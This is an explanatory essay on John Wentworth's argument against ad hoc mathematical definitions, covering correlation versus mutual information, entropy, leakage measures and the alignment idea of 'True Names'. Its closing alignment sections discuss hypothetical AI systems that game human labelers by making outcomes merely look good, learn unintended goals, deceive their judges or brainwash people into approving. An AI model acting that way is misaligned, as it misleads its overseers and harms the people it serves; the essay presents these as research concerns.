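# John Wentworth's case against ad hoc mathematical definitions

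## What does Wentworth say is wrong with ad hoc definitions?

The ad hoc definitions that concern John Wentworth are formulas that someone chooses without arguing for them over the many others that would fit the reasons given. Wentworth criticized such definitions in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, where he writes as johnswentworth. He posted it on 15 March 2021, according to LessWrong's *Definitions* listing, and clarified several of its points in the roughly 60 comments that followed.

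In his 2021 essay, Wentworth argues that a few sensible properties are not enough reason to trust a formula to stand in for a concept, because many formulas will share those properties and most of them will fail to match the concept in some cases. Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, introduced him in episode 15 (2022) as someone who focuses on formalizing abstraction. The essay grew out of a conversation with Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher. It never mentions AI, but Wentworth connected it to AI in later work.

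### Correlation and mutual information

The essay's main example compares two measures of how variables are related. One is Pearson's correlation coefficient, ρ, which measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. It is the covariance, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], where E means the average, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. It lies between −1 and 1. At either extreme the data fall exactly on a sloping line, and at 0 the best-fitting line is flat, so the line doesn't help predict one variable from the other.

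Mutual information comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded with *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). It rests on entropy, the average number of bits (yes-or-no answers) that a sender needs to communicate the value of a variable under the best possible code. In symbols, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely values has 2. If the receiver already knows some other variable Y, the sender may need fewer bits, and the average in that case is the conditional entropy H(X|Y). Mutual information is the saving:

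I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Swapping X and Y doesn't change the saving. Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues (2005) note that it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, that is, when learning one doesn't change the probabilities for the other.

### The story of the secret messages

Wentworth begins in the early twentieth century, with people looking for a way to measure how much information one variable contains about another, such as how much a noisy thermometer reading reveals about an engine's real temperature. Karl Pearson suggests the square of the correlation coefficient, ρ². This looks reasonable because ρ² is zero when there is no information, and when it is one, either variable can be worked out from the other. It is also symmetric and easy to calculate.

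Then an engineer arrives from Bell Telephone, which has a contract to build secure communications for the military. The company needs to be sure that the data outsiders can see contain no information about the secret message. The engineer is advised to design the system so that the two have zero correlation. A few years later, an unhappy colonel visits to say that the enemy has been reading the messages. Shannon, who works at Bell Labs, proposes using mutual information as the measure instead. The engineers redesign the system to bring mutual information to zero, and the enemy has a much harder time reading the messages.

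The story is fictional, as Wentworth confirmed when a reader asked for a reference. The real Shannon did write a confidential report on the mathematics of cryptography, but not for the reason given in the story. The story is therefore not evidence that engineers make this mistake in practice. The argument needs it only to illustrate a mathematical fact, that two variables can have zero correlation even when one completely determines the other.

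A commenter gave an example small enough to check by hand. Let X be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let Y = X². X is what the enemy sees and Y is the secret.

| X | Y = X² | XY |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | −8 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |

The average of X is 0, and so is the average of XY, because the negative entries cancel the positive ones. The covariance and correlation are therefore 0, even though anyone who sees X can square it to get Y. Mutual information does detect the leak. Y is 1 or 4 with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. Once X is known, Y is certain, so the conditional entropy is 0. The mutual information is the difference between the two entropies, 1 bit, which is all the information in the secret.

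### Why not test more functions?

Bell's engineers could try to repair the first design by also requiring zero correlation between X² and Y, between X and sin(Y), and so on. In the commenter's example, the X² test would catch the leak, since X² and Y have a correlation of 1. But somebody has to think of squaring X, and Wentworth points out that the number of design constraints grows quickly.

Suppose the secret has m possible values and the visible signal has n. Each zero-correlation test is one equation on the table of joint probabilities, and ruling out every possible dependence takes (m − 1)(n − 1) independent equations. The commenter's four-by-two table requires three tests, but a 100-bit secret and a 100-bit signal require more than 10⁶⁰. If a designer uses fewer, some leak could still pass them all.

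Another commenter observed, though, that extending the patch to require *all* functions of X and Y to be uncorrelated makes it equivalent to Shannon's condition of zero mutual information. These functions include one that is 1 when X falls in some set A and 0 otherwise, and a similar one for Y and a set B. The covariance of the two is the probability that both events happen minus the product of their separate probabilities. If that difference is zero for every choice of A and B, then X and Y are independent by definition, and independence is equivalent to zero mutual information. The largest correlation that any pair of functions can reach is called the maximal correlation, and *On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* (2024) lists among its basic properties that it is zero if and only if the variables are independent.

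Maximal correlation and mutual information are zero in the same cases, but they measure the size of a leak differently. In the commenter's example, the maximal correlation is 1 and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the secret were X itself instead of X², the maximal correlation would still be 1, but the mutual information would be 2 bits. Someone who only wants to rule out leaks could use either measure, but has to choose between them to say how large a leak is.

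### From the story to the argument

Wentworth first argues that correlation is a measurable proxy for information that matches the intended concept in ordinary cases but not in all of them, whereas mutual information is a true definition. He then appeals to Goodhart's law, the principle that a proxy stops being a good proxy once it becomes the target of optimization. Many everyday variables have roughly linear relationships, so a high correlation usually does go with a lot of information. But the enemy in the fable searches for cases where variables have zero correlation and yet still carry information about each other. "Optimization pressure" here means a search of this kind, whether by an adversary, a market or a trained system.

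This explains what went wrong, but it would have given Bell little help in recognizing which formula was the proxy before the colonel's visit. Wentworth says people find out in the long run by using a definition on many different problems and proving theorems about it. That is too slow for choosing among candidates, because the space of possible formulas is enormous. He reports having spent months manipulating symbols without success. He therefore proposes guiding the search with intuition about what the answer should look like.

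Wentworth borrows a maxim from the physicist John Wheeler: "Never make a calculation until you know the answer." Today in Science History's *Spacetime Quotes* traces it to *Spacetime Physics* (1992), which Wheeler wrote with E.F. Taylor. In the surrounding passage, Wheeler tells students to make a quick estimate, to try a simple argument from symmetry or conservation before a derivation, and to enjoy the surprise if the guess turns out wrong.

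Following the maxim can lead a researcher to miss a discovery. In *Learning too well from Wheeler*, Goldman (2010) recalled a thesis adviser's suggestion to calculate the beta function, which describes how the strength of a force changes with energy, for a family of theories called non-abelian gauge theories. The function was positive in every theory known at the time, and a negative one would have helped to explain experiments on the strong nuclear force. Goldman asked whether there was any reason to expect a different sign. Nobody had one, so Goldman didn't do the calculation. Over a year later, David Gross, David Politzer and Frank Wilczek did it, and they later won a Nobel Prize. It took Goldman about a decade to find the physical argument that would have predicted the negative sign.

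That warning is fair, but it applies only partly to Wentworth's problem, because Goldman knew exactly what to calculate and someone still looking for a definition of information does not. One commenter raised a more relevant objection, that people develop intuitions by playing with symbols. Wentworth replied that such play is often useful and sometimes necessary, but that it mostly produces results near the starting point, and hard problems tend to need something further away.

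### Demands as equations

Correlation also has intuitive support. Pearson's proposal in the story meets several demands, which are properties that any measure of information must intuitively have. So intuitive support alone doesn't distinguish the good definition from the bad one. Wentworth explains the difference with an analogy he credits to Shimi, in which the demands are like a set of equations and a definition is like a solution to them. A good set of demands has only one solution, whereas the demands behind ρ² have a great many.

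To show this, Wentworth applies the exponential function to both variables before taking the correlation, which gives ρ(e^X, e^Y)². If X and Y are independent, so are e^X and e^Y, and the new measure is zero. If the new measure is one, then e^X and e^Y lie on a straight line, so each variable still determines the other. The new measure is also symmetric. Everything in the case for ρ² applies equally well to this measure and to endless others. Wentworth calls this freedom to change the formula while still meeting the requirements "degrees of freedom."

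The freedom to choose among rival measures matters because they give different answers. In the commenter's four-value example, everything has leaked, but ρ² is 0, as if nothing had, and ρ(e^X, e^Y)² is about 0.14, as if only a little had. The demands did not determine the right answer in this case, so whoever picked ρ² chose one by accident. Adding more demands would rule out some rivals. Requiring symmetry, for example, would eliminate Wentworth's other example, ρ(X², sin(Y) + 2Y − 3)², because its value changes when X and Y are swapped. But the exponential version and many others would still meet the demands.

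Shannon starts from a description of the quantity rather than a list of properties that a measure ought to have. He describes it as the average number of bits needed to send X, minus the average number needed when the receiver already knows Y. Wentworth says that this has zero degrees of freedom, because someone who accepts the description has nothing left to choose. He adds that it takes "a couple approximations." Any such account needs at least one, because real messages use whole numbers of bits and a code therefore reaches the entropy only as an average over long runs of messages. The argument does not settle whether bits saved is the right idea of information for every purpose.

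A reader asked why anyone should expect exactly one formula to fit a concept. Wentworth replied that equations can legitimately pick out a whole set. The equation x² + y² + z² = 1 describes a sphere, and it is enough if the intended concept is a sphere. But if the concept is a particular circle on that sphere, and someone adds z = 4x − y just to get a circle, that choice is ad hoc and there is no reason to think it gives the intended circle. He treated vague concepts the same way. Mathematics has tools for vagueness, such as probability, and the vagueness in the formula should match the vagueness in the concept. This requirement is looser than the one in the essay, because the solutions have to match the concept but there can be one or many of them.

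The analogy also changes what people can learn when a definition fails. Bell's engineers relied on the assumption that nobody can read a message if the visible data contain no information about it. This was a further belief about information, not one of the demands that led to ρ². When such a belief turns out false of a formula, Wentworth sees two possibilities: the formula does not capture the concept, or the intuition was wrong. If the intuition was wrong, it should be possible to translate the mathematics back into an ordinary example that shows where it misled. With an ad hoc definition, the first explanation is always possible, so people learn little about the concept from the failure. If the demands really do leave only one formula, then an intuition must be wrong, either the one that failed or one of those that went into the demands.

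### Ad hoc and unrigorous are different faults

One commenter read Wentworth's argument as a plea for more rigor, and used the history of calculus as an example. Newton and Leibniz worked with infinitesimals, quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number but not quite zero. To find the slope of x², they would increase x by an infinitesimal dx, divide the resulting change in x² by dx to get 2x + dx, and then drop the leftover dx. The method gave correct answers, but nobody could consistently explain why dx could be divided by in one step and treated as zero in the next. Later mathematicians replaced infinitesimals with limits, defining the slope as the number the ratio approaches as the change in x shrinks toward zero. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson gave infinitesimals themselves a rigorous foundation. The commenter called the early version ad hoc because it lacked one.

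Wentworth disagreed with that one line. He held that infinitesimals were, at least at first, less ad hoc than limits, because they stayed closer to the intuitive idea of a slope at a point. The arguments that should single out a definition are reasons for thinking that one formula rather than another matches the concept, not derivations from the axioms of set theory. People can have the right formula before they know the rules that would make it rigorous.

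The reverse can also happen, as with the correlation coefficient. Its formula is exact, statisticians have proved a great deal about it, and it is a sensible measure of how closely two variables follow a straight line. It is ad hoc only as a measure of information, and proving more theorems about linear relationships would not have kept the colonel's messages secret.

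## Does singling out one formula make a definition robust?

Mutual information is the essay's only worked example of a definition that leaves no choice of formula, so Wentworth's inference should hold there if it holds anywhere. This requires that no other formula meets the demands, and that this uniqueness is why the enemy in the fable can no longer read the messages. Both claims are only partly true.

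### Which demands single out entropy?

Mutual information is a difference between two entropies, so its uniqueness depends on that of entropy. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, listed three properties that a measure H of uncertainty should have:

- **Continuity.** A small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in H.
- **Growth.** When all outcomes are equally likely, H is larger if there are more of them.
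- **Grouping.** If someone splits a choice into two steps, H for the whole choice is H for the first step plus H for the second, weighted by how often the second step is needed.

Shannon's example of grouping has three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A fair coin could decide whether the first outcome happens. If it doesn't, a second choice, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, decides between the other two. The second choice is needed only half the time, so H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½H(2/3, 1/3).

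Shannon proved that only −K Σ p log p has all three properties, where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. The same example shows roughly why. Choosing among 6 equally likely outcomes amounts to choosing among 2 and then among 3, so the grouping property requires H to add when the numbers of outcomes multiply. The only increasing function that does this is a logarithm. Now put the 6 outcomes into groups of three, two and one, which have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. H for the choice among all six is log₂ 6 bits, and this must equal H for the choice of group plus the average H for the choice within it. H for the choice of group is therefore log₂ 6 − ½ log₂ 3 − ⅓ log₂ 2, or about 1.46 bits, which matches Shannon's formula. The same method works for any rational probabilities, and continuity extends the result to irrational ones.

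Shannon called this theorem "in no way necessary for the present theory" and wrote that the real justification of his definitions would lie in their implications. For example, suppose a source produces H bits of entropy per symbol and a channel carries C bits per second. A good enough code can send symbols at any average rate below C/H per second, and no code can send them faster than C/H. Wentworth's argument is closer to this result than to the three properties, because it starts from the number of bits a sender needs.

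The list of properties also stops singling out one formula if someone accepts a little less than grouping. In 1961 the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, considered replacing it with additivity, the demand that the uncertainty of two independent experiments be the sum of their separate uncertainties. This is much weaker, because it doesn't cover a second step that depends on the result of the first. A whole family of formulas meets it, along with the other usual demands:

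H_α = (1/(1−α)) log₂ Σ p^α, for any positive α other than 1

Shannon's entropy is the limit as α approaches 1. With α = 2, the three outcomes above have an entropy of about 1.36 bits, whereas grouping would require about 1.42. As α increases, the most likely outcomes count for more, and in the limit of infinite α the formula becomes −log₂ of the highest probability, which is known as min-entropy.

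Rényi also worked out how Shannon's entropy differs from the rest of the family. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, and Shannon's entropy is the ordinary average of these values, while the others average them on an exponential scale. He thought it appropriate to treat them all as measures of entropy. Whether someone has good reason to prefer the ordinary average may depend on their purpose. Someone who pays for every bit of a long series of messages does, because the total cost is close to the number of messages times the average cost.

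### Why zero mutual information keeps a secret

When mutual information is zero, the secret message and the visible data are independent, so seeing the data doesn't change how likely each possible message is. The enemy's best guess and its chance of being right stay the same, no matter how much computing power the enemy has. Any other measure that is zero in exactly these cases would have given Bell the same guarantee.

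In an earlier paper, Rényi (1959), in *On Measures of Dependence*, started from a list of seven demands, much as Pearson does in the fable. A measure of dependence should:

- have a value for every pair of variables that aren't constant;
- be symmetric;
- lie between 0 and 1;
- be 0 exactly when the variables are independent;
- be 1 whenever one variable is a function of the other;
- stay the same when someone relabels the values one-to-one;
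- equal the size of the ordinary correlation when the variables have a joint normal (bell-curve) distribution.

The absolute value of ordinary correlation meets only three of the seven requirements, those for symmetry, range and jointly normal variables. Maximal correlation, the largest correlation possible between a function of one variable and a function of the other, meets all seven.

Maximal correlation isn't the only measure with all seven properties. It is easy to build another by taking the larger of maximal correlation and √(1 − e^(−2I)), a rescaled form of mutual information proposed by E. H. Linfoot. Both are zero only at independence, both ignore relabelling, both agree with ordinary correlation in the normal case, and maximal correlation ensures that the result is 1 when it should be. Linfoot's measure alone doesn't have all seven properties, although Rényi wrote that it does.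 In the Y = X² example from the comments on Wentworth's essay, the mutual information is 1 bit and Linfoot's measure is about 0.87, when it should be 1. *Mutual Information and Maximal Correlation as Measures of Dependence* (Bell, 1962) counts only maximal correlation, of the measures Rényi considered, as meeting the whole list.

This combined measure can differ a lot from maximal correlation. Suppose X takes one of a million equally likely values, and Y copies X half the time and is a fresh random draw otherwise. The maximal correlation is 0.5, while the mutual information is about 9 bits and Linfoot's measure is above 0.999. Choosing maximal correlation based on Rényi's list would therefore be ad hoc by the essay's standard. Yet a system designed to have zero maximal correlation would keep the messages just as secret as Shannon's does.

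Requiring the measure to be zero *exactly when* the variables are independent protects the messages. Pearson in the fable requires only that it be zero when there is no information. If he had also required the converse, he would have ruled out ρ² at once, and many other formulas would have remained. Wentworth's way of looking for definitions still has an advantage, because Rényi had to think of putting independence on the list, whereas it follows from Shannon's description in terms of bits. A definition like Shannon's is more useful to someone who doesn't know which property will matter later.

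Adding demands can also go too far. Arató, Katona and colleagues (2021), in *Rényi 100, Quantitative and Qualitative (In)dependence*, point out that maximal correlation isn't continuous, so a tiny change in the probabilities can change it drastically. This matters when estimating dependence from data. If no value occurs twice in a sample, there are functions that send both members of each observed pair to the same number, so the sample's maximal correlation is 1 even if the variables are independent. Mutual information has a similar problem. Computed directly from 1,000 such pairs, it is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, though the true value may be 0.

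Arató and colleagues report that no measure could be continuous and meet all of Rényi's demands, because continuity conflicts with being unchanged by every one-to-one relabelling. They propose four demands instead. A measure should be zero exactly at independence, be continuous, be unchanged by changes of scale and similar transformations, and be 1 only when such a transformation turns one variable into the other. They intend the list to state what any good measure should satisfy and to rule out those that don't. This is a more modest use of demands than Wentworth's, and it works even if several measures meet them.

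### When some information leaks

Most real systems leak some information. When a login page rejects a password, for example, the attacker can rule out that guess. Designers need to compare leaks of different sizes, and the choice of measure matters a lot for that comparison.

In 2009 the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith gave two small programs that show this. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (Ngo and Huisman, 2013) describes them for a secret 64-bit number, with all 2⁶⁴ values equally likely. One program outputs the secret if it is a multiple of 8 and outputs 1 otherwise. The other always outputs the last 9 bits of the secret.

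The secret determines the output in both programs, so the mutual information is the entropy of the output. For the nine-bit program, that is 9 bits. The all-or-nothing program outputs 1 with probability 7/8, which contributes ⅞ log₂(8/7), or about 0.17 bits. The rest of the time it outputs one of many values, each with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, which contributes ⅛ × 64 = 8 bits. The total is 8.17 bits, so the nine-bit program is worse by this measure.

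But an attacker who gets a single guess would prefer the all-or-nothing program, because it reveals the whole secret one time in eight. After the nine-bit program runs, 55 bits are still unknown, so a guess succeeds one time in 2⁵⁵.

| | All-or-nothing program | Nine-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance that one guess succeeds | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
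| Leakage measured by min-entropy | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

The last row is Smith's alternative. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides, reproduces his reasoning. He suggested defining a measure directly from the guarantee people want, rather than inventing one and then trying to prove that it gives good guarantees. He started from the chance of guessing the secret in one try and converted it into bits, which gives min-entropy, the extreme member of Rényi's family. The leakage is the min-entropy before the program runs minus the min-entropy afterwards. This approach is in the spirit of Wentworth's advice, but it leads to a different formula because Smith began with a different question.

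This is a difficulty for the essay, because Wentworth suggests that people can predict where mutual information will apply by thinking about how hard it is to guess X after learning Y. For an attacker with one guess, that prediction can fail when the leak isn't zero, as it does for Smith's two programs. Wentworth could reply that his essay leaves room for such surprises, since finding the only definition that meets a set of requirements can show that an intuition was mistaken. Here the mistake would be thinking that "how much information leaked" and "how easy the secret is to guess" are the same thing. That seems right to me about the concept, but a designer who had trusted the unique formula would still have picked the wrong program.

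Min-entropy also fails in some cases. Ngo and Huisman compare a password checker, which reveals whether a guess is correct, with a program that reveals whether the secret is in the upper or lower half of its range. Min-entropy assigns each a leak of 1 bit, because each doubles the average chance of guessing the secret in one try. Mutual information assigns almost 0 bits to the password checker and 1 bit to the halving program, which fits what an attacker could do with repeated questions. An attacker who halves the range each time would find a 64-bit secret in 64 steps, while trying passwords one by one could take up to 2⁶⁴ steps.

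Zero leakage by min-entropy doesn't guarantee independence either. Suppose a secret answer is "no" with probability 0.9. A quarter of the time, the visible data raise the probability of "yes" from 0.1 to 0.4, and the rest of the time they rule "yes" out. With or without the data, the best single guess is always "no" and is right 90% of the time, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But the mutual information is about 0.23 bits, so an engineer who wanted to rule out every leak would be right to prefer Shannon's measure.

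The comparison also depends on what the attacker already knows. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) points out, in response to Smith, that a different distribution of secrets can reverse the order of his programs. If the attacker knows that the secret isn't a multiple of 8, the all-or-nothing program always outputs 1 and reveals nothing new, while the other program still reveals the last bits. Ngo and Huisman describe a growing view that no single measure of leakage will suit every case.

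### Observers with limited computing power

A commenter on Wentworth's essay raised a different problem. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. If someone computes hash(X) and hash(X+1) for a random number X and then deletes X, the two results share a lot of mutual information, because an observer with unlimited computing power could try every possible X until one matched the first result, and then work out the second. No realistic observer could find the connection. The commenter concluded that mutual information can count information that nobody can use, which is the opposite error from correlation, which can miss information that is there.

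For keeping secrets, counting too much shared information is safer than counting too little. But a designer who insisted on zero mutual information would have to reject most of the encryption that people use, and would need a secret key at least as long as the message. Encrypted messages sent over the internet usually share mutual information with the original text, and their security depends on how long it would take to recover that text.

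Another commenter replied that mutual information has an exact meaning for noisy channels, where it is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit reliably. The first commenter accepted this for channels that only add noise, but noted that a channel that hashes its input can have perfect mutual information and still be useless for sending messages. A further reply added that the result applies in the limit of many uses, so it is little help in understanding a channel that someone can use only once. The exact meaning therefore depends on assuming unlimited computing and long runs of messages.

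A commenter in the same thread suggested a 2026 paper on "epiplexity" as a possible way to handle limited computing power. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer with a fixed computing budget can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. The budget is part of the definition, so anyone using the measure has to specify the observer.

### Unique for what purpose?

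Wentworth's reply about the sphere and the circle, that demands may rightly fix a whole set of answers, can account for some of these results. A designer who wants to rule out leaks entirely may use any measure that is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Ranking partial leaks requires a narrower set. Wentworth said that anyone who expects intuition to pick out one particular circle needs an intuitive argument for that expectation. In Smith's example, the argument has to include how many guesses the attacker gets, which the concept of information alone doesn't settle.

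An exchange about variance in the comments shows how a purpose can single out one formula. One commenter suggested that variance, the average squared distance from the mean, was ad hoc, since the average of the plain distances, or of their cubes, would also measure spread. The best reason the commenter knew for squaring was that squares are easier to calculate with.

Another commenter answered that the variances of independent variables add up, and pointed to the central limit theorem. The sum of many independent draws from one distribution with finite variance approximately follows a bell curve that depends only on the mean and variance of the draws. Wentworth agreed and went further, saying that any measure of spread that isn't equivalent to variance will leave out something that matters for the total.

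For example, let one variable be −1 or 1 with equal probability. Let another be 0 with probability 1/2, and −2 or 2 with probability 1/4 each. The average distance from the mean is 1 for both, but their variances are 1 and 2. The sum of 100 independent draws has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 for the first variable and about 14 for the second. Anyone who measured spread by average distance would expect the two sums to vary equally.

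So variance is not ad hoc for someone who adds up many independent quantities, such as an insurer estimating next year's total claims. The same argument doesn't justify using it for other jobs. The commenter who defended variance also noted that the average distance from the median is the smallest average distance that a group of points must travel to meet in one place. Someone choosing where people along a road should meet should use that measure, because squaring the distances could put the meeting point in the wrong place.

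## Why would AI alignment need definitions like this?

Wentworth's 2021 essay came out of a conversation about a problem in AI alignment. Adam Shimi had written a mathematical definition of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system acts as if it is pursuing a goal, and Wentworth objected that the definition was ad hoc. Shimi accepted the criticism in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021). Alignment researchers use "deconfusion" to mean making a vague idea clear enough to reason about.

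Shimi trained in theoretical computer science, where proofs feel more like real work than arguments about what words mean. He warned that researchers with this background are tempted to turn a muddled discussion into a formula as fast as they can, and that they can then keep proving things about the formula without checking that it fits the original idea. He advised them to imagine that the formula has failed and look for the reason, and to collect examples of what the idea does and doesn't cover before writing any mathematics. But he recommended that readers from philosophy and the social sciences try building more mathematical models.

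He also passed on Wentworth's suggestion to formalize a concept for one application at a time. Wentworth added in a comment that this works only if people go on to other applications and then unify the results. He generally expects to need at least three applications, as different from each other as possible, and compared the process to triangulating a point on a map.

### From human labels to True Names

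Shimi warns about choosing a bad formula. A later essay, *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022), discusses why alignment should need formulas at all. Agent foundations is research aimed at finding mathematical accounts of agency, goals, optimization and world models.

Wentworth starts from what he calls "the obvious stupid idea" for aligning an AI, which is to have people label plans, actions or outcomes as good or bad and train the AI to pursue the good ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, is one version. He sees two problems with this idea. First, people will sometimes label bad things as good, so the training favors whatever looks good to them. Second, even if every label is correct, the AI may learn some other goal that happened to earn good labels during training. Evolution, for example, selected humans for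 reproductive success, but humans developed other goals and invented condoms to prevent pregnancy.

Neither error has to matter much in ordinary life, where most things that look good to people are good. The errors become serious under optimization pressure, because of Goodhart's law. Wentworth tells the story of a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and huge, useless ones when they rewarded the total weight. A powerful AI that optimized for appearances could produce a world that looks wonderful to the people doing the labeling but has none of the good things it appears to have.

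Wentworth rejects the conclusion, which many people draw, that every measure is a proxy and will fail if optimized hard enough. He gives a modern version of his fable about Bell. Engineers make sure that a device's leaked radio signal has zero correlation with its internal signals, but an adversary gets around this with fourth-order statistics, which average products of four values where correlation averages products of two. Zero mutual information would have defeated any analysis of the radio signal alone. Wentworth calls a formulation like mutual information a True Name, meaning one that keeps working as intended under strong optimization pressure. He first wrote that a True Name must be "precise," and changed the word to "robust" after a commenter objected.

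People can succeed without True Names. Competition and reputation produced good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of either, and Wentworth accepts that developers might also stumble on a way to align AI. But people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often with disastrous results, and both of the AI failures he describes look fine at first. He argues that without a True Name, people might not notice the mistake until it was too late to fix.

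The most direct remedy for the first failure would be a True Name for human values. Another would be a "pointer" to them, a process that arrives at the right values without anyone writing them down, much as a market arrives at good nails. A definition of "goal" or "optimizer" would help with the second failure by letting researchers inspect a trained system for unintended goals.

A commenter asked how this leads to topics as remote as abstraction. Wentworth replied with an imagined conversation in which a philosopher says that Alice and Bob both want an apple, and an alignment researcher tries to program the example. The philosopher suggests that wanting means having a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. But the inputs to Alice's utility function are variables in her model of the world, so the researcher needs to know what a world model is. The researcher also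 needs to know what connects the "apple" variable to a real apple, because without that connection Alice might only want a pattern in her sense data. Wentworth's research on abstraction starts from questions like this one.

### How to recognize a True Name

In the 2021 essay, the reason to trust a definition was that the arguments for it leave only one formula. *Why Agent Foundations?* relies on other evidence. One sign of a True Name is that people can start from many different instances of a concept and arrive at the same formulation. The harder test is to show, by proof and experiment, that anything that fits the formulation also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

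Wentworth illustrated this with how someone might have studied force in 1665. A spring's stretch can measure how hard something pulls, but that alone gives no reason to expect the measure to work elsewhere. People trust the modern concept largely because force equals mass times acceleration in an enormous range of experiments. Finding that relationship required a good definition of acceleration, so the search for one True Name becomes a search for several. For mathematical concepts such as information, proofs provide most of the support that experiments provide for force.

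These tests resemble the slow method of using a definition on many problems and proving theorems about it, which Wentworth had set aside in 2021 as a way of choosing among candidates. The two essays are compatible if uniqueness helps people find a candidate and they use the later tests to judge it. Mutual information passes the later tests mainly because of results such as Shannon's theorem about noisy channels.

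### Can anyone achieve zero leakage?

A commenter on the 2022 essay objected that nobody can confirm two physical signals share no information. Mutual information computed from a sample can be well above zero even when the variables are independent. For real equipment, the true value will almost never be exactly zero, because nearby objects affect each other in many small ways.

Wentworth answered that Goodhart problems come from proxies that fail to generalize, and that mere approximation is harmless. Let u be the true utility of a plan and v a proxy that is within ε of u for every possible plan. Let a be the plan with the highest v and b the plan with the highest u. Then:

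u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because u and v are close, and the middle step holds because a scores best on the proxy. Choosing by the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε. If plans score from 0 to 100 and the proxy is never off by more than 1 point, the loss is at most 2 points, however many plans an AI searches through. Correlation has no such guarantee, because it can be 0 even when everything has leaked.

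The bound is correct, but its condition must hold for every possible plan, including plans nobody has thought of, and checking a proxy on familiar plans can't show that it does. The commenter made a similar point about the radio, that a finite sample can't guarantee even an approximate value of mutual information. Wentworth replied that engineers don't need a method that works for any device, just as programmers can write loops that are sure to finish even though no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will. The commenter didn't accept the comparison, because programmers can read their code but engineers know the laws of physics only from observation.

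A third person suggested, as a compromise, that a good definition protects engineers against clever uses of a channel they know about, but not against a channel they have missed, such as the vibration of the equipment. Wentworth thought this was basically right. He added that a proof from stated assumptions rules out many unforeseen attacks at once, and that if the guarantee fails anyway, engineers learn that one of their assumptions was false.

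Another objection is that two signals can reveal the key together even when neither reveals anything about it alone. Let A be one bit of the radio signal and B one bit of the device's electricity use, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the other. The key is A xor B, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

| A (radio) | B (electricity) | Key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
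| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An adversary who sees only that A is 0 still finds both keys equally likely, and the same is true of B. Each signal therefore has zero mutual information with the key. But an adversary who sees both knows the key for certain, so the pair has 1 bit of mutual information with the key, the maximum possible. Wentworth's claim about the radio holds only if the adversary has no other source of information. The right requirement is zero mutual information between the key and everything the adversary can observe, taken together. The formula for mutual information covers this case, but engineers still have to decide which observations to include.

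### Are human values too messy?

Some readers doubted that human values have a True Name. One commenter suggested that even the pointer would be messy, because people cannot cleanly separate their "real values" from their biases.

Wentworth replied that things usually look messy until somebody understands them. The value of a nail is fairly complicated, yet competitive markets and reputation systems point to it, and both have clean mathematical descriptions. As an undergraduate in systems biology, he had told his adviser that some of their research goals were unrealistic because biology was inherently messy, but he later decided he had been completely wrong. He thought it would be good evidence of real messiness if many capable people failed to find a True Name despite strong incentives, but so few people have the skill to find one that the failures so far don't show much.

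The first commenter objected that markets produce good nails only within limits, and would stop doing so if, for example, the factory owner became too clever. Wentworth saw that as a point in his favor, since the mathematics of markets shows when they fail. That is an advantage, but nails are an easy case because buyers already know what they want a nail to do. Another commenter described a harder case: a person's preferences can contradict each other and change with experience, so somebody has to decide which of them an AI should follow. If the AI should do whatever the person will later approve of, it could brainwash them into approving.

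### Does a goal have to survive optimization?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, questioned in 2022 whether alignment needs a measure of value that can withstand a powerful search. He agreed that an AI built to find the plan with the highest score will exploit any flaw in the scoring, and that requiring a flawless score leaves little freedom in how to specify it. He proposed not building such an AI. He compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about his mother's judgment that he is working hard. Only the second child gains from fooling her.

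In the same way, an AI that cares about making diamonds would have no reason to look for plans that only seem to produce them. It could predict that fooling itself would lead to fewer diamonds, and avoid doing so. Turner thinks values like this don't need to be perfect. For example, two students who differ slightly in how much they care about grades and learning will probably both do well at school.

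A critic replied that a perfectly instilled goal is as unrealistic as a perfect judge, and that it isn't obvious which imperfect version would work better. If the instilled value is far enough off, the AI won't try to deceive its judge, but it may compete with people for resources. Turner's argument is strongest against the first of Wentworth's two failures, in which the AI learns to make things look good. It mostly doesn't resolve the second, because developers would still need to know whether the AI had learned to care about diamonds or about something else that led to the same behavior in training. A definition of "goal" could help them check, even if no AI used the definition as a target.

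### Trying to do for optimization what Shannon did for information

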